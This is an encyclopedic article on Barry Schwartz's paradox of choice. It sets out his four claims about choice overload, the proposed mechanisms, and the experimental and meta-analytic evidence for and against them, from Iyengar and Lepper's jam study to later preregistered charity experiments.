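# The Paradox of Choice: Barry Schwartz's Claim That More Options Reduce Satisfaction

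## Schwartz's argument and the theory it challenges

The paradox of choice is the claim that, past some point, giving people more options leaves them worse off. Psychologists call this harm "choice overload". The paradox takes its name from *The Paradox of Choice*, a 2004 book by the American psychologist Barry Schwartz, who taught at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania. Schwartz drew on experiments, surveys and national statistics to argue that the abundance of choice in rich countries, above all the United States, had become a source of paralysis, regret and unhappiness. The book became a bestseller. Its conclusion contradicts a principle that many social scientists take almost for granted.

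According to the theory Schwartz challenges, a new option cannot hurt anyone who is free to ignore it. Someone who likes one of the six soups in a small shop can still buy it in a larger shop that sells those six among its 230. The shopper gains if one of the added soups is better and otherwise loses nothing. More generally, call the set of options a person is offered an assortment. If assortment B includes everything in assortment A, then the best option in B is at least as good as the best in A, or max(B) ≥ max(A).

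That inequality is beyond dispute, but concluding from it that more options cannot make a rational person worse off requires two further assumptions. The first is that finding the best option takes no time, effort or money, and the second is that an option is worth the same to its owner regardless of the alternatives. Schwartz denies both. He calls the standard view "logically compelling" but empirically false.

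### The thesis and its four parts

Schwartz argues that choice is good only up to a point. He writes that life with no choice is "almost unbearable", and that the first options give people autonomy and control and let them get what suits them. As options multiply, drawbacks appear and grow, until choice "no longer liberates, but debilitates". His opening example is a trip to buy jeans. He ended up with a pair that was fine, but a purchase that used to take five minutes had become a long process of choosing among slim, easy and relaxed fits, which caused him a good deal of self-doubt.

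In *The Tyranny of Choice* (2004), an article for *Scientific American*, Schwartz borrowed the principle that good things satiate and bad things escalate from Clyde Coombs of the University of Michigan and George Avrunin of the University of Massachusetts. He proposed that the good feelings from choice rise quickly and level off, while the bad feelings keep climbing as a few options become many, so their sum rises to a peak and then falls. He drew these curves as a schematic, without specifying how many options produce the peak, but he judged that American society had "long since passed that point".

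The thesis contains at least four separate claims, which later sections refer to by number. With more options, people:

1. choose less often, because they put the decision off or walk away;
2. are less satisfied with what they chose;
3. suffer more if they are maximizers, people who try to find the best available option;
4. are less happy as a society, and even more depressed.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. If a shopper leaves a large display without buying anything, that supports claim 1, but the shopper may be content and have saved a few dollars. Claims 1 to 3 could all be true of jeans and salad dressing while claim 4 was false, because how well a life goes depends mostly on things other than shopping.

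### Maximizing and satisficing

The distinction behind claim 3 comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Schwartz and Ward, 2004) recounts that Simon, in work published between 1955 and 1957, argued that people often "satisfice": they take the first option that passes some threshold of acceptability. A threshold makes choosing manageable, because weighing every option against every fact that might be relevant would never end.

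A satisficer stops searching once an option meets their threshold, which can be very high. A maximizer who finds a good sweater hides it under a pile of other sizes and checks the shop down the street, because they cannot know it is the best without seeing the rest. Nobody checks every option, and nobody maximizes in every part of life. Schwartz describes himself as a satisficer about nearly everything except food.

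Extra options should do a satisficer no harm, and may help by making it more likely that one will be good enough. The problem would then be limited to maximizers, or to decisions in which people maximize, unless abundance also turns satisficers into maximizers. Schwartz thinks it might, because he had never cared about the cut of his jeans until a shop assistant offered him several, but he calls the idea "pure speculation".

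### How more options could do harm

The book offers several psychological mechanisms, and some depend on the number of options much more directly than others.

Part of Schwartz's argument concerns opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up by choosing one option over another. In standard economics only the next-best alternative counts, because the person could have had only one of the others. Schwartz objects that people compare features as well as whole options. Someone who goes out to a restaurant on Saturday night may have passed up a film (the most stimulating choice), a jazz club (the most relaxing), dancing (the best exercise) and dinner at home with friends (the most intimate). Each rejected option is the best in some respect, so each leaves a small sense of loss, and a longer list leaves more of them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people also feel losses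 more keenly than gains of the same size, so comparing options can make all of them less appealing. Lyle Brenner and his collaborators found this pattern when they asked people to price magazine subscriptions or flights. In the version Schwartz reports, people consistently priced an item lower when they saw it with three others than when they saw it alone.

Schwartz's book describes a set of hypothetical shopping questions that clarify the mechanism and its limits. Researchers described a one-day sale on a popular Sony CD player at $99, and 66 percent of respondents said they would buy it, while the rest would wait. When the researchers added a better Aiwa player at $169, also well below its list price, 27 percent chose each player and 46 percent would wait. When they replaced the good Aiwa with an inferior one at its full price of $105, the Sony's share rose to 73 percent. Both assortments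 had two players instead of one, but the effects were opposite. So hard trade-offs put people off here, and the number of options matters only to the extent that larger assortments contain more of them. That is likely for jobs or apartments, but much less obvious for a shelf with one clearly superior product.

Regret is more directly linked to the number of options. It depends on feeling responsible for the result and being able to imagine a better one, and more options increase both. A bank customer who picks the slower of two lines can regret that choice, while one who waits in a single long line is only annoyed. Expecting regret can stop people from choosing at all, which would produce claim 1, and regret afterwards makes them enjoy what they chose less, which would produce claim 2.

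More options also raise expectations. On holiday in a small town on the Oregon coast, Schwartz bought a so-so bottle of wine from a shop that stocked about a dozen, and was satisfied with it. He thinks the same bottle would have disappointed him if it had come from a shop with hundreds, because he would have expected to find something very good.

Schwartz argues that adaptation, the fading of pleasure as a person gets used to something, makes the effort of choosing less worthwhile. He does not say that people tire faster of things they picked from a large assortment. He weighs the effort of choosing against how long the buyer enjoys the purchase. Four months of research into a stereo is reasonable for fifteen years of enjoyment but silly for six months. More options mean more research, and adaptation shortens the enjoyment that would justify it. Someone who bought the stereo in an afternoon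 therefore avoids most of this problem.

Of the mechanisms Schwartz describes, social comparison is the least connected to the number of options. He reasons that a large assortment is hard to evaluate, so people look at what others have bought and then keep comparing themselves with others. But much of the comparison he describes has causes other than having more options. Television and film show ordinary people how the rich live. Some goods, such as a secluded acre at the seashore, are naturally scarce, so people must compete for them no matter what shops stock.

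Self-blame comes last. A buyer who can't find jeans that fit can blame the manufacturers if only two kinds exist, but if there are fifty, a bad fit looks like the buyer's own mistake. Schwartz connects this to Martin Seligman's research on learned helplessness, the passivity that sets in when animals or people learn that nothing they do makes a difference. In 1978 Seligman and his colleagues revised the theory, proposing that failure leads to depression when people attribute it to causes that are personal, lasting and general ("I can't do anything right"). Schwartz argues that abundant choice pushes people toward the personal explanation. His argument from disappointing purchases to claim 4 depends heavily on this step.

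### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, each option's value is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, *n* such numbers divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the best option has an average value of *n*/(*n* + 1) and the runner-up (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). If inspecting each option takes time and effort equivalent to losing 0.01 in value, a person who inspects them all and picks the best ends up, on average, with *n*/(*n* + 1) − 0.01*n*.

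| Options | Expected best | Expected runner-up | Net value of inspecting all | Net value of stopping at the first option above 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Going from 6 options to 24 raises the expected value of the best one by about 0.10, but inspecting them all subtracts 0.18 more. The net value of inspecting every option is highest with nine options. The ninth raises the expected value of the best option by 1/90, slightly more than inspecting it subtracts, and the tenth raises it by 1/110, slightly less.

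The last column follows a satisficer with a threshold of 0.86. At that threshold, the expected gain from looking at one more option equals the penalty for looking. The next option has about a 14 percent chance of being better, by about 0.07 on average, which gives an expected gain of about 0.01. If no option meets the threshold, the satisficer takes the best one seen. The satisficer does better as the assortment grows, even with the same 18 extra options that hurt the exhaustive searcher. This is a simple example of claim 3, and it requires no psychological assumption except that the exhaustive searcher refuses to stop looking.

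The runner-up column is harder to interpret. The gap between the best option and the runner-up shrinks from 0.14 to 0.04. An economist would say that the decision matters less with 24 options, because someone who takes the second-best by mistake loses so little. Schwartz would point out that the chooser now gives up something worth 0.92 instead of 0.71. Both are correct, but the numbers don't measure whether people feel the smaller gap or the greater value of what they gave up.

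His point about features can be put in the same terms. Suppose each option has five features, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their average. The best of 6 options is worth about 0.66, and the best of 24 about 0.75. An imaginary option that combined the top score on every feature would rise from 0.86 to 0.96, so the gap between it and the best real option widens slightly, from about 0.19 to about 0.21. Someone who compares a purchase with that imaginary option could therefore be a little less satisfied, even though the purchase is clearly better.

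### Why not inspect nine and stop?

The obvious objection is that people who end up with 0.72 could do better by searching less. A person facing 24 options can inspect nine, ignore the rest and get 0.81. A person who stops at the first option that meets a sensible threshold does better still. Simon had already argued that satisficing is the maximizing strategy once the effort of gathering information is counted. On this view, Schwartz's maximizers are bad at maximizing because they inspect too many options.

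Schwartz anticipates the point and replies that "maximizing is not a measure of efficiency. It is a state of mind." Someone who wants the best will not be satisfied with a search that stopped early, however good the reasons for stopping. He also gives several reasons why ordinary shoppers fail to ignore options they don't need. They see advertisements and notice what other people own. They also extend the search one shop or catalog at a time, so they go from 6 options to 30 without ever deciding to consider 30. He thinks the most important reason is that people don't suspect the options are the problem, and blame the traffic or the sales staff after a bad afternoon's shopping.

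This is believable, but the book also contains evidence that people often ignore options out of habit, which spares many of them from having to choose. Schwartz reports that supermarket shoppers tend to buy what they usually buy and don't notice 75 percent of the competing items. Almost twenty years after the breakup of the American telephone monopoly, AT&T still had 60 percent of the market. When competition came to electricity in Philadelphia, only an estimated 15 percent of customers shopped for a better deal.

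Schwartz reasonably replies that the telephone and electricity customers' inattention may cost them money now that regulators no longer watch prices for them. Similarly, employees choosing among retirement funds often divide their contributions equally, so an employer who offers one cautious fund and five speculative ones may lead a worker to expose 83 percent of her savings to the stock market without realizing it. These are cases of people choosing badly, a problem that Schwartz listed separately from paralysis and dissatisfaction when he restated his thesis in an interview for RNZ's *Choice overload* (2016). They count against the standard view, but they don't show that anyone felt overloaded.

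### The advice, and the worry about paternalism

The book ends with eleven recommendations, most of which are meant to block one of the mechanisms. Schwartz advises people to limit their own options, for example by making it a rule never to visit more than two shops for an item of clothing. He also advises them to look for "good enough", pay less attention to what others have, and lower their expectations, for instance by keeping great wine for special occasions even if they can afford it every night.

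Schwartz's oddest recommendation is to make decisions irreversible, and it has some experimental support. Researchers had people choose among photographs they had printed themselves, or among art posters, and let only some of them swap later. Almost nobody did, yet those who could have swapped were less satisfied with their choice than those who couldn't. Participants did not expect the option to affect how they felt. Schwartz argues that people do the mental work of coming to like a choice only once it is final. The right to swap is itself an extra option, and it leaves the photographs and posters unchanged, so the result challenges the standard view more directly than most of the book's evidence does.

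Winston Fletcher, a visiting professor of marketing, reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in *Free with all options* (2004). He found the diagnosis outstanding but the remedies "feeble", singling out the advice to keep a notepad by the bed and list things to be grateful for. A more awkward problem is that the advice can work only if people can learn to disregard options. To that extent, the standard view was right about what people can do, and the disagreement narrows to what they actually do and how much effort it takes them to do otherwise.

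If people handle large assortments badly, someone else could reduce the options for them, but doing so invites the charge of paternalism. Schwartz himself gives the strongest reason for that charge when he says that any restriction on choice is bound to deprive someone of the chance to pursue something of value. He usually answers that people should set their own limits. "Few Americans would favor passing laws to limit choices," he wrote in *Scientific American*, before turning to what individuals can do.

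This defense is incomplete because it addresses what Americans would accept, not whether such laws would be justified. Schwartz also goes beyond self-help. In the same article, he questions plans to let people choose their own Social Security investments and Medicare drug coverage. In the book, he suggests that social institutions could relieve people by setting firmer rules about what they owe to family and community. He admits that this would reduce individual freedom somewhat, but adds that a society that leaves the matter to each person is not neutral, because it has already chosen freedom.

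The argument is most persuasive when somebody has to decide which options to offer anyway. In the 2000 presidential election, Al Gore proposed a single drug plan for the elderly, with a panel of experts to decide its coverage, and George W. Bush proposed a range of private plans. Neither proposal would have taken away an option that retired people already had. Schwartz's answer doesn't justify removing products that a shop already sells. By 2016 he was recommending a gentler remedy, telling RNZ that personalized recommendations could help people choose from large assortments if they could trust whoever made the selection and didn't mind giving up some privacy. He still held that there is a "sweet spot" between too little choice and too much.

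### Has abundance made whole societies less happy?

Claim 4 is the most ambitious of the four, and Schwartz supports it with a different kind of evidence, trends over time. While American output more than doubled over about thirty years, the share of people who called themselves "very happy" fell by about 5 percent, a drop he puts at 14 million people. By some estimates, depression was ten times as common in 2000 as in 1900. The suicide rate among American college students tripled in thirty-five years. In Louis Harris polls, the share of Americans who felt left out of things going on around them rose from 9 percent in 1966 to 37 percent in 1986. Schwartz says their control over their own lives was growing during that period.

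None of these series measures choice. They show that some bad things increased during decades when the number of options also increased. Many other things changed in those decades, and Schwartz himself mentions weaker ties to family and neighbors, rising individualism, more divorce and more stress. He draws heavily on the political scientist Robert Lane, who considers the loss of close relationships a major cause. Choice may have contributed to some of these changes too, but trend data alone cannot establish this. The depression figures are also weakened by considerable changes over the twentieth century in what doctors counted as depression.

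Comparisons between societies don't establish that more choice makes people less satisfied. Wealth per person in Japan grew fivefold in forty years, presumably bringing many new products, but measured happiness didn't change. This counts against the view that abundance makes people happier, but it isn't evidence that abundance makes them unhappy. Youth suicide rose steeply in France and Norway between the 1970s and 1990, but fell in Japan and West Germany, where consumer goods were also plentiful. The Amish of Pennsylvania, who have few life choices, suffer depression at less than a fifth of the national rate, according to the book. But they also have a shared faith and an exceptionally close community, so we can't tell from that figure whether limited choice, faith or community protects them.

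Schwartz has acknowledged that this part of his argument is uncertain. In *Scientific American* he wrote that no single factor explains the decline in well-being, and he told RNZ that he was speculating about the path from self-blame to clinical depression. Writing for an academic audience in the year the book came out, Schwartz and Ward called the case that more choice lowers well-being "highly inferential". For more specific evidence, they turned to experiments in which researchers controlled the number of options, beginning with one that used a tasting table of jams.

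## Experiments on jam, essays, chocolates and charities

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published three experiments in an article called *When Choice is Demotivating*. These became the best-known experimental evidence for Schwartz's argument, and much of the later research on choice overload consists of attempts to repeat or explain them.

### Jam

Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table near the entrance of Draeger's, an upscale grocery store in California that stocked about 300 jams. On two consecutive Saturdays they displayed either 6 or 24 jams from a single brand, Wilkin & Sons, switching every hour. They left out the most familiar flavors so that shoppers couldn't just look for an old favorite. Everyone who stopped received a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. To use it, they had to find a jar on the store's regular shelf and take it to the checkout.

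The large display attracted more people. Of the 242 shoppers who passed it, 145 (60 percent) stopped, compared with 104 of the 260 (40 percent) who passed the small one. But only 4 of the people who stopped at the large display (3 percent) bought jam, compared with 31 of those who stopped at the small one (30 percent).

Both percentages count only people who stopped, which could be misleading because, as Iyengar and Lepper acknowledged, the 24 jars may have drawn in curious people who never meant to buy jam. Counting everyone who walked past removes this problem. About 12 percent of passers-by bought jam when the small display was out (31 of 260), compared with about 1.7 percent when the large one was (4 of 242). The gap is still sevenfold, so the difference in who stopped can't explain it.

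Scheibehenne (2008) pointed out in the dissertation *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* that all the jam buyers faced a large assortment in the end, because they had to fetch their jam from the shelf. If 24 jams put people off at the table, the shelf should also have put off those who had seen only six. The experiment therefore tests overload only if shoppers made up their minds at the table, and nobody can check whether they did, because Iyengar and Lepper didn't record which jams people bought. Perhaps the six jars worked as a short list of recommendations, which made the shelf easier to face. In that case the small display helped people, and the large one may have done no harm.

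The six jams that shoppers saw may also have happened to be unusually good without anyone knowing it. Iyengar and Lepper had students rate the flavors by name, then picked some that the students liked, some that they disliked and some in between. When Scheibehenne tried the same procedure with another brand, the two jams with the least appealing names were among those that shoppers tasted and bought most often.

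Iyengar and Lepper also assigned displays to hours but analyzed the shoppers as if each had been assigned independently. People who shop in the same hour share conditions such as how crowded the store is and who is serving at the table. Two Saturdays contain few hours, so the result is less certain than it would be if 502 passers-by had been assigned independently. The gap is so large that a couple of unusual hours probably didn't create all of it, but we would need the hourly figures to be sure.

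Even at face value, the jam study bears only on claim 1, that people with more options choose less often.

### Essays and chocolates

In the second experiment, students in a psychology course could earn extra credit by writing a short essay. Some received a list of 6 topics and others a list of 30. Of those with the short list, 74 percent wrote an essay, compared with 60 percent of those with the long one, and the essays from the short list were somewhat better.

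This too supports claim 1, and it avoids the problem of the shelf, because the students with six topics never faced the other 24. But the evidence is weaker in another way, because a gap of 14 percentage points among 193 students only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, even if every student counts as an independent case. They weren't really independent, because Iyengar and Lepper gave out the lists by class section. One or two hardworking sections could account for much of the difference, and an analysis that allowed for this might well have found nothing significant.

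The chocolate experiment had the best design of the three. Participants chose and tasted one Godiva chocolate from an assortment of 6 or 30, while a third group tasted one the experimenters gave them. Iyengar and Lepper divided the 30 chocolates into five sets of six and rotated the sets, so the small assortments were as good on average as the large one. At the end, they offered participants a box of chocolates in place of a cash payment.

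| | 6 options | 30 options | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chocolate (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.46 | 4.92 |
| Took chocolates instead of cash | 48% | 12% | 10% |

The satisfaction ratings are direct evidence for claim 2, that people are less satisfied with what they choose from a larger assortment. They also fit Schwartz's view that some choice is better than none, since people with 30 options were still more satisfied than people with no choice. The payment result probably reflects how much people had enjoyed the chocolate or the experiment, although it is often read as support for claim 1. Everyone chose their payment from the same two options, a box of chocolates or cash, however many chocolates they had been offered earlier.

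People's feelings while choosing were more mixed. They enjoyed choosing from 30 chocolates more than choosing from 6 (6.0 against 4.7 on the seven-point scale), but they also found it more difficult (4.5 against 3.3) and more frustrating (3.1 against 2.2).

The two groups that had a choice contained 33 and 34 people, so the 48 and 12 percent who took the chocolates were 16 and 4 people. A difference that big is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. A rough 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 16 to 57 percentage points.

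None of the three experiments sorted people into maximizers and satisficers, so they provide no evidence about claim 3. Claim 4 is about whole societies, so an experiment with jam or chocolate could not test it.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale Berlin store that stocked 280 jams. He used a brand with 24 unusual flavors, displayed either 6 or all 24 of them, and switched displays every hour on two Saturdays. So that the result would not depend on one particular set of six, he alternated between two sets, one of which he picked at random. In total, 504 customers stopped at the table. Thirty-three percent of those who saw the small display bought a jam, compared with 32 percent of those who saw the large one.

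Researchers often express such results as an effect size, *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Here a positive *d* means the larger assortment did worse. The California jam study gives a *d* of 0.77 and the Berlin study gives 0.03. The large display in Berlin didn't draw a bigger crowd than the small one. Over the same number of hours, 239 people stopped at the large display and 265 at the small one.

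It seems unlikely that the Berlin study missed an effect because it was too insensitive. Purchases did vary between the two Saturdays. On the first, when the coupon was worth one euro, 46 percent of customers used it, compared with 24 percent on the second, when it was worth half that, though the second Saturday was also busier. Scheibehenne calculated that a study of this size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original, and would have had about a 95 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.3. That calculation is a bit generous, since he too switched displays by the hour and analyzed customers as independent.

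The two studies still differed in some ways. Iyengar told Scheibehenne that the jars in California had been somewhat disordered. His were in neat rows, which may have made 24 jams easier to take in. The Berlin store also attracted many tourists, who may have enjoyed browsing more than people doing their weekly shopping.

To address the concern about tourists, he ran a similar study with Spanish red wines at an organic grocery store in a residential area. Of the 280 customers who stopped, 38 percent of those who saw 12 wines bought a bottle, compared with 35 percent of those who saw 3. Twelve wines may not be enough to overload anyone, so this is weaker evidence than the jam study. But it makes the problem of the shelf look worse, because 30 of the 48 people who bought a wine after seeing the small display chose one that hadn't been on the table, so many of them must have decided at the shelf.

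The chocolate result has not held up well either. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010), a meta-analysis of research on choice overload, included an unpublished experiment in which Greifeneder offered 80 people either 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. He found no significant difference, and the effect (*d* = −0.20) slightly favored the larger assortment.

Scheibehenne ran a closely matched experiment with jelly beans and 66 people. As in the original, participants who chose from 30 options found the choice harder, more frustrating and more enjoyable than those who chose from 6. But they weren't less satisfied with the jelly bean they ate. They rated it 6.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.2 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later, 26 of the 33 people who had chosen from 30 options walked to an office three floors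 up to collect a free box of jelly beans, compared with 21 of the 33 who had chosen from 6.

The jelly-bean study had too few people to rule out a small harm from having more options. Its satisfaction ratings are compatible with a *d* anywhere from about −0.7 to about 0.25, but not with the *d* of 1.0 that he calculated for satisfaction in the original chocolate study, which also involved a trivial choice.

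### Searching for the missing condition

Other researchers did find overload, sometimes a lot of it. *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2009) describes an experiment in which 70 percent of people were willing to buy a pen when they had 8 to 14 to choose from, but only 33 percent when they had 16 to 20. Perhaps overload occurs only under some condition, called a moderator, that the Berlin studies lacked. The three psychologists looked for one in a series of experiments with 598 people.

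In the restaurant experiment, students chose between 30 euros in cash and a 40-euro voucher for one restaurant on a list, with a 1-in-40 chance of receiving what they chose. The short list consisted of the favorites of people who had seen the long one, which gave it an advantage. In the charity experiments, people could keep one euro (or one dollar, in Indiana) or give it to a charity on a list. They decided in private and sealed their answer in an envelope.

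| Experiment | Options | Chose a restaurant or donated |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, Berlin | 5 / 30 | 30% / 35% |
| Well-known charities, Berlin | 2 / 30 | 83% / 93% |
| Little-known charities, Berlin | 5 / 40 | 66% / 68% |
| Charities, Indiana | 5 / 40 / 79 | 81% / 87% / 87% |
| Charities, Berlin, with a written reason | 5 / 40 / 80 | 88% / 72% / 74% |

In the first four experiments, people chose slightly more often from the longer lists, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Longer lists reduced giving only in the last experiment, where anyone who donated had to write down why they had picked that charity and not another. The reasons averaged 74 characters with 5 charities and about 100 with 40 or 80, which suggests that a choice from a longer list was harder to justify. This fits Schwartz's argument about responsibility and regret. Someone who has to explain a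 decision to a boss or a spouse would plausibly prefer to have fewer alternatives.

The evidence for it is thin, however. Scheibehenne and colleagues didn't vary the need to give a reason within a single experiment, but compared this experiment with the earlier ones, and they warned readers to interpret the result with caution. The source of the money also differed. In the earlier Berlin experiment people received a coin and could give it away, while in this one they had to give up money they had already earned. Both comparisons were significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same figures gives p-values of about 0.07 and 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Nobody in California had to justify buying jam, so the need to give a reason can't explain the original result.

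The last experiment in the series bears on claim 3. Participants in Germany and the United States each chose one classical CD from a set of 6 and another from a set of 30, so the researchers could compare each person's reactions to both. They also measured participants' tendency to maximize, but found no sign that it made overload more likely. Expertise and how people searched through the CDs made no reliable difference either.

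### Preregistered tests with charities

Researchers who measure satisfaction, regret, difficulty and purchases have several chances to find an effect, and may be tempted to emphasize whichever one appears. Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data, so readers can see which results they predicted. The practice was rare in psychology when the studies above took place.

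Lindkvist and Luke (2022), in *Set Size and Donation Behavior*, preregistered an online experiment with 501 people. Each participant received a bonus of 25 pence and could keep it or give it to a charity on a list. Most earlier experiments had compared two or three list lengths and could have missed a peak between them. This one used 16 lengths, from 2 charities to 80. Lindkvist and Luke predicted that giving would rise at first and then fall as the lists grew longer, and that the fall would be smaller among people with clear preferences among causes.

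None of the predictions came true. 63 percent of participants donated, and the length of the list made no detectable difference, whether or not participants had clear preferences. The researchers were confident that there was no meaningful effect. That seems right for moderate changes, because their estimate implies that going from 5 charities to 40 would change the share of donors by at most about 6 percentage points in either direction. But going from 2 to 80 could still change it by about 13 points, which would matter to a charity.

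The computer also picked the charities at random, so a person who saw only two had a 64 percent chance of seeing none from their favorite cause, compared with less than 1 percent for a person who saw 20. That advantage of the longer lists could have hidden any tendency they had to put people off. But the standard theory says a larger assortment helps because people are more likely to find what they want, so removing that advantage would change the question being tested.

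*Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) reports a much larger preregistered experiment in the United Kingdom, in which 2,248 people made decisions about real donations. Participants first picked a cause, such as animal welfare, and then saw 5 or 40 local charities working on it. They did this twice, each time with 100 tokens, worth £1.25, to keep or give away. The researchers predicted that people would give less when shown 40 charities.

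People gave slightly more when they had more charities to choose from. The average donation was 66.3 tokens with 40 charities and 62.9 with 5, and the estimated difference in the main statistical models was about 5 tokens, or 6 pence. Letting people divide their money among several charities had a larger effect, raising donations by about 16 tokens. However, this freedom to combine options doesn't require a longer list.

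Among people who could pick only one charity, those who saw 40 both times were more satisfied with their decision than those who saw 5 both times (3.75 against 3.60 on a five-point scale), which is the opposite of claim 2. But the people who saw 40 also found the decision harder and regretted it more. Yeganloo and colleagues describe their results as choice deprivation, meaning that people had fewer options than they wanted, rather than overload. The regret doesn't fully fit that description, since it is one of the harms that Schwartz predicted. Yeganloo and colleagues had also preregistered the overload hypothesis, and arrived at the deprivation interpretation after seeing the data.

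In the second round, compared with people who saw 5 charities twice, those who went from 5 to 40 gave almost 9 tokens more, but those who saw 40 twice did not give detectably more. The extra giving may therefore have had more to do with the pleasant surprise of a longer list than with its length. The experiment is also a poor test of whether a long list discourages people from giving at all, because the researchers recruited only people who had donated at least £50 in the past year, and anyone who didn't want to take part could leave before seeing a list.

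Other experiments on giving, however, have found that more options reduce donations. Yeganloo and colleagues discuss one by Hilmy and others on an Indonesian donation website in 2023, where donations were highest when visitors saw 3 recipients, lower with 8 and lower still with 10. The recipients were individual people, shown with photographs and detailed stories about their lives. Reading ten such stories may well take more effort than scanning a list of forty charities, and may well make it more painful to turn the others down.

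## Pooled experiments and data from real markets

Some experiments find choice overload and others don't, which may be due to chance or to real differences in the people and products involved. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies of the same question, helps to tell these apart. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Scheibehenne and two fellow psychologists pooled 63 comparisons between a smaller and a larger assortment, 16 of them from their own research. The comparisons came from 50 experiments in which 5,036 people chose among options as varied as jams, lotteries, vacations and dating partners. The smaller assortments had 7 options on average and the larger ones 34.

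### An average close to zero

Some of the experiments measured how satisfied people were with their choice, while others measured whether people chose anything. To combine the results, the researchers converted each one into an effect size, *d*, which is again positive when the larger assortment did worse. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average person with the small assortment is more satisfied than about 69 percent of people with the large one, compared with 50 percent when *d* is 0.

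They then assumed that the result of each experiment *i* has three parts:

*d*ᵢ = *D* + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *D* is the average effect across experiments, *u*ᵢ is the gap between that average and the true effect in experiment *i*, and *e*ᵢ is chance error, which tends to be larger when fewer people take part. The estimated average was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Even at 0.12, the average person with the small assortment would be more satisfied than only about 55 percent of people with the large one.

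But the true effects seem to vary a lot. The researchers estimated that 68 percent of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments and the rest from chance, and that the true effects had a variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 30 percent are above 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect, and about 26 percent are below −0.2.

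A few extreme results may account for much of this variation. When the researchers removed the six highest and six lowest results, the share of variation due to real differences fell to 22 percent, while the average stayed at about zero. That test is a little unfair, because removing the extremes from any set of results makes the rest look more alike. The researchers also entered zero for seven effects reported only as negligible. This barely changes the average, which was already near zero, but it may also make the results look less varied than they were.

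### How opposite effects cancel out

In an experiment published in 2003, the marketing researcher Alexander Chernev had people pick a chocolate from either 4 or 16, then measured how willing they were to swap it. People with no clear idea of their ideal chocolate were more willing to swap if they had picked from 16 rather than 4 (*d* = 0.72), while those with a clear ideal were less willing (*d* = −0.36).

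The average of these two effects depends on who takes part. With equal numbers of both kinds of people it is 0.18, and if two-thirds have a clear ideal it is exactly zero, although a third of the participants would still be considerably worse off with 16 chocolates. Several other experiments in the meta-analysis found that the effect depended on the conditions:

| Choice | Options | Less overload when | *d* | More overload when | *d* |
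|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | 4 / 16 | People have a clear ideal | −0.36 | They have no clear ideal | 0.72 |
| Pencils | 6 / 30 | Descriptions list one feature | −0.12 | They list six | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 6 / 30 | Descriptions list four features | −0.28 | They list nine | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | 6 / 30 | People have plenty of time | 0.08 | They have to hurry | 1.21 |
| Jelly beans | 10 / 50 | People decide whether to buy, then pick | −0.67 | They pick, then decide whether to buy | 0.22 |

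These experiments were small, so the individual numbers are rough. The 1.21 for people in a hurry comes from 21 participants, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to more than 2.

### Moderators and publication bias

A meta-analysis can test a moderator, such as whether people have a clear ideal, only if it varies across enough studies. Scheibehenne and colleagues tested eight study characteristics together and found that four mattered.

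People with expertise or clear preferences benefited more from larger assortments, with a *d* about 0.50 lower than for other people. Experiments that measured consumption also favored larger assortments, by 0.87, but that result came from one pair of researchers who let people help themselves to jelly beans, and it isn't clear that eating more of them is a benefit.

The other two moderators, publication status and year, reflect how research is published more than how people choose. Results in journals had a *d* 0.27 higher than unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. The effect also shrank by about 0.05 with each later year. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that surprising findings are easier to publish at first, and that follow-up studies then often find weaker effects. Someone who read only the early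 journal articles would therefore have overestimated how common overload is.

The effect of having more options did not detectably depend on whether the experiment took place in the United States, whether the choice was real or hypothetical, or whether researchers measured satisfaction or choosing. So the pooled experiments give no general support to the claim that people choose less often when they have more options, or to the claim that they are less satisfied.

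The size of the larger assortment didn't predict the effect either, which is a problem for Schwartz's claim. If choice becomes harmful past some point, experiments with 60 options should find more harm than experiments with 15. The researchers also fitted a curve, in case the effect changed direction as assortments grew, but it explained only 2 percent of the variation.

### Whether overload occurs, or when

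Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2010) objected in *Commentary on Scheibehenne, Greifeneder, and Todd Choice Overload* that an average over such different conditions is uninformative. They argued that earlier research had already documented many cases of overload, so the interesting question was "not whether choice overload occurs but when it occurs".

In *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) answered that most of the experiments had tried to show a general effect of having more options, and that several researchers had looked for one without finding it. The three had originally left out people with clear preferences and people under time pressure, but added both groups because the journal's reviewers, one of whom had co-written the critical commentary, asked them to.

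They also repeated the analysis without the disputed results:

- Without people who had clear preferences, expertise or little time, the average *d* was 0.04, from 56 comparisons.
- When they also dropped five other results that critics might dispute, it was 0.07, from 51.
- Without people who had clear preferences, expertise or little time, and without the psychologists' own studies, it was 0.14, from 37, and the confidence interval still included zero.

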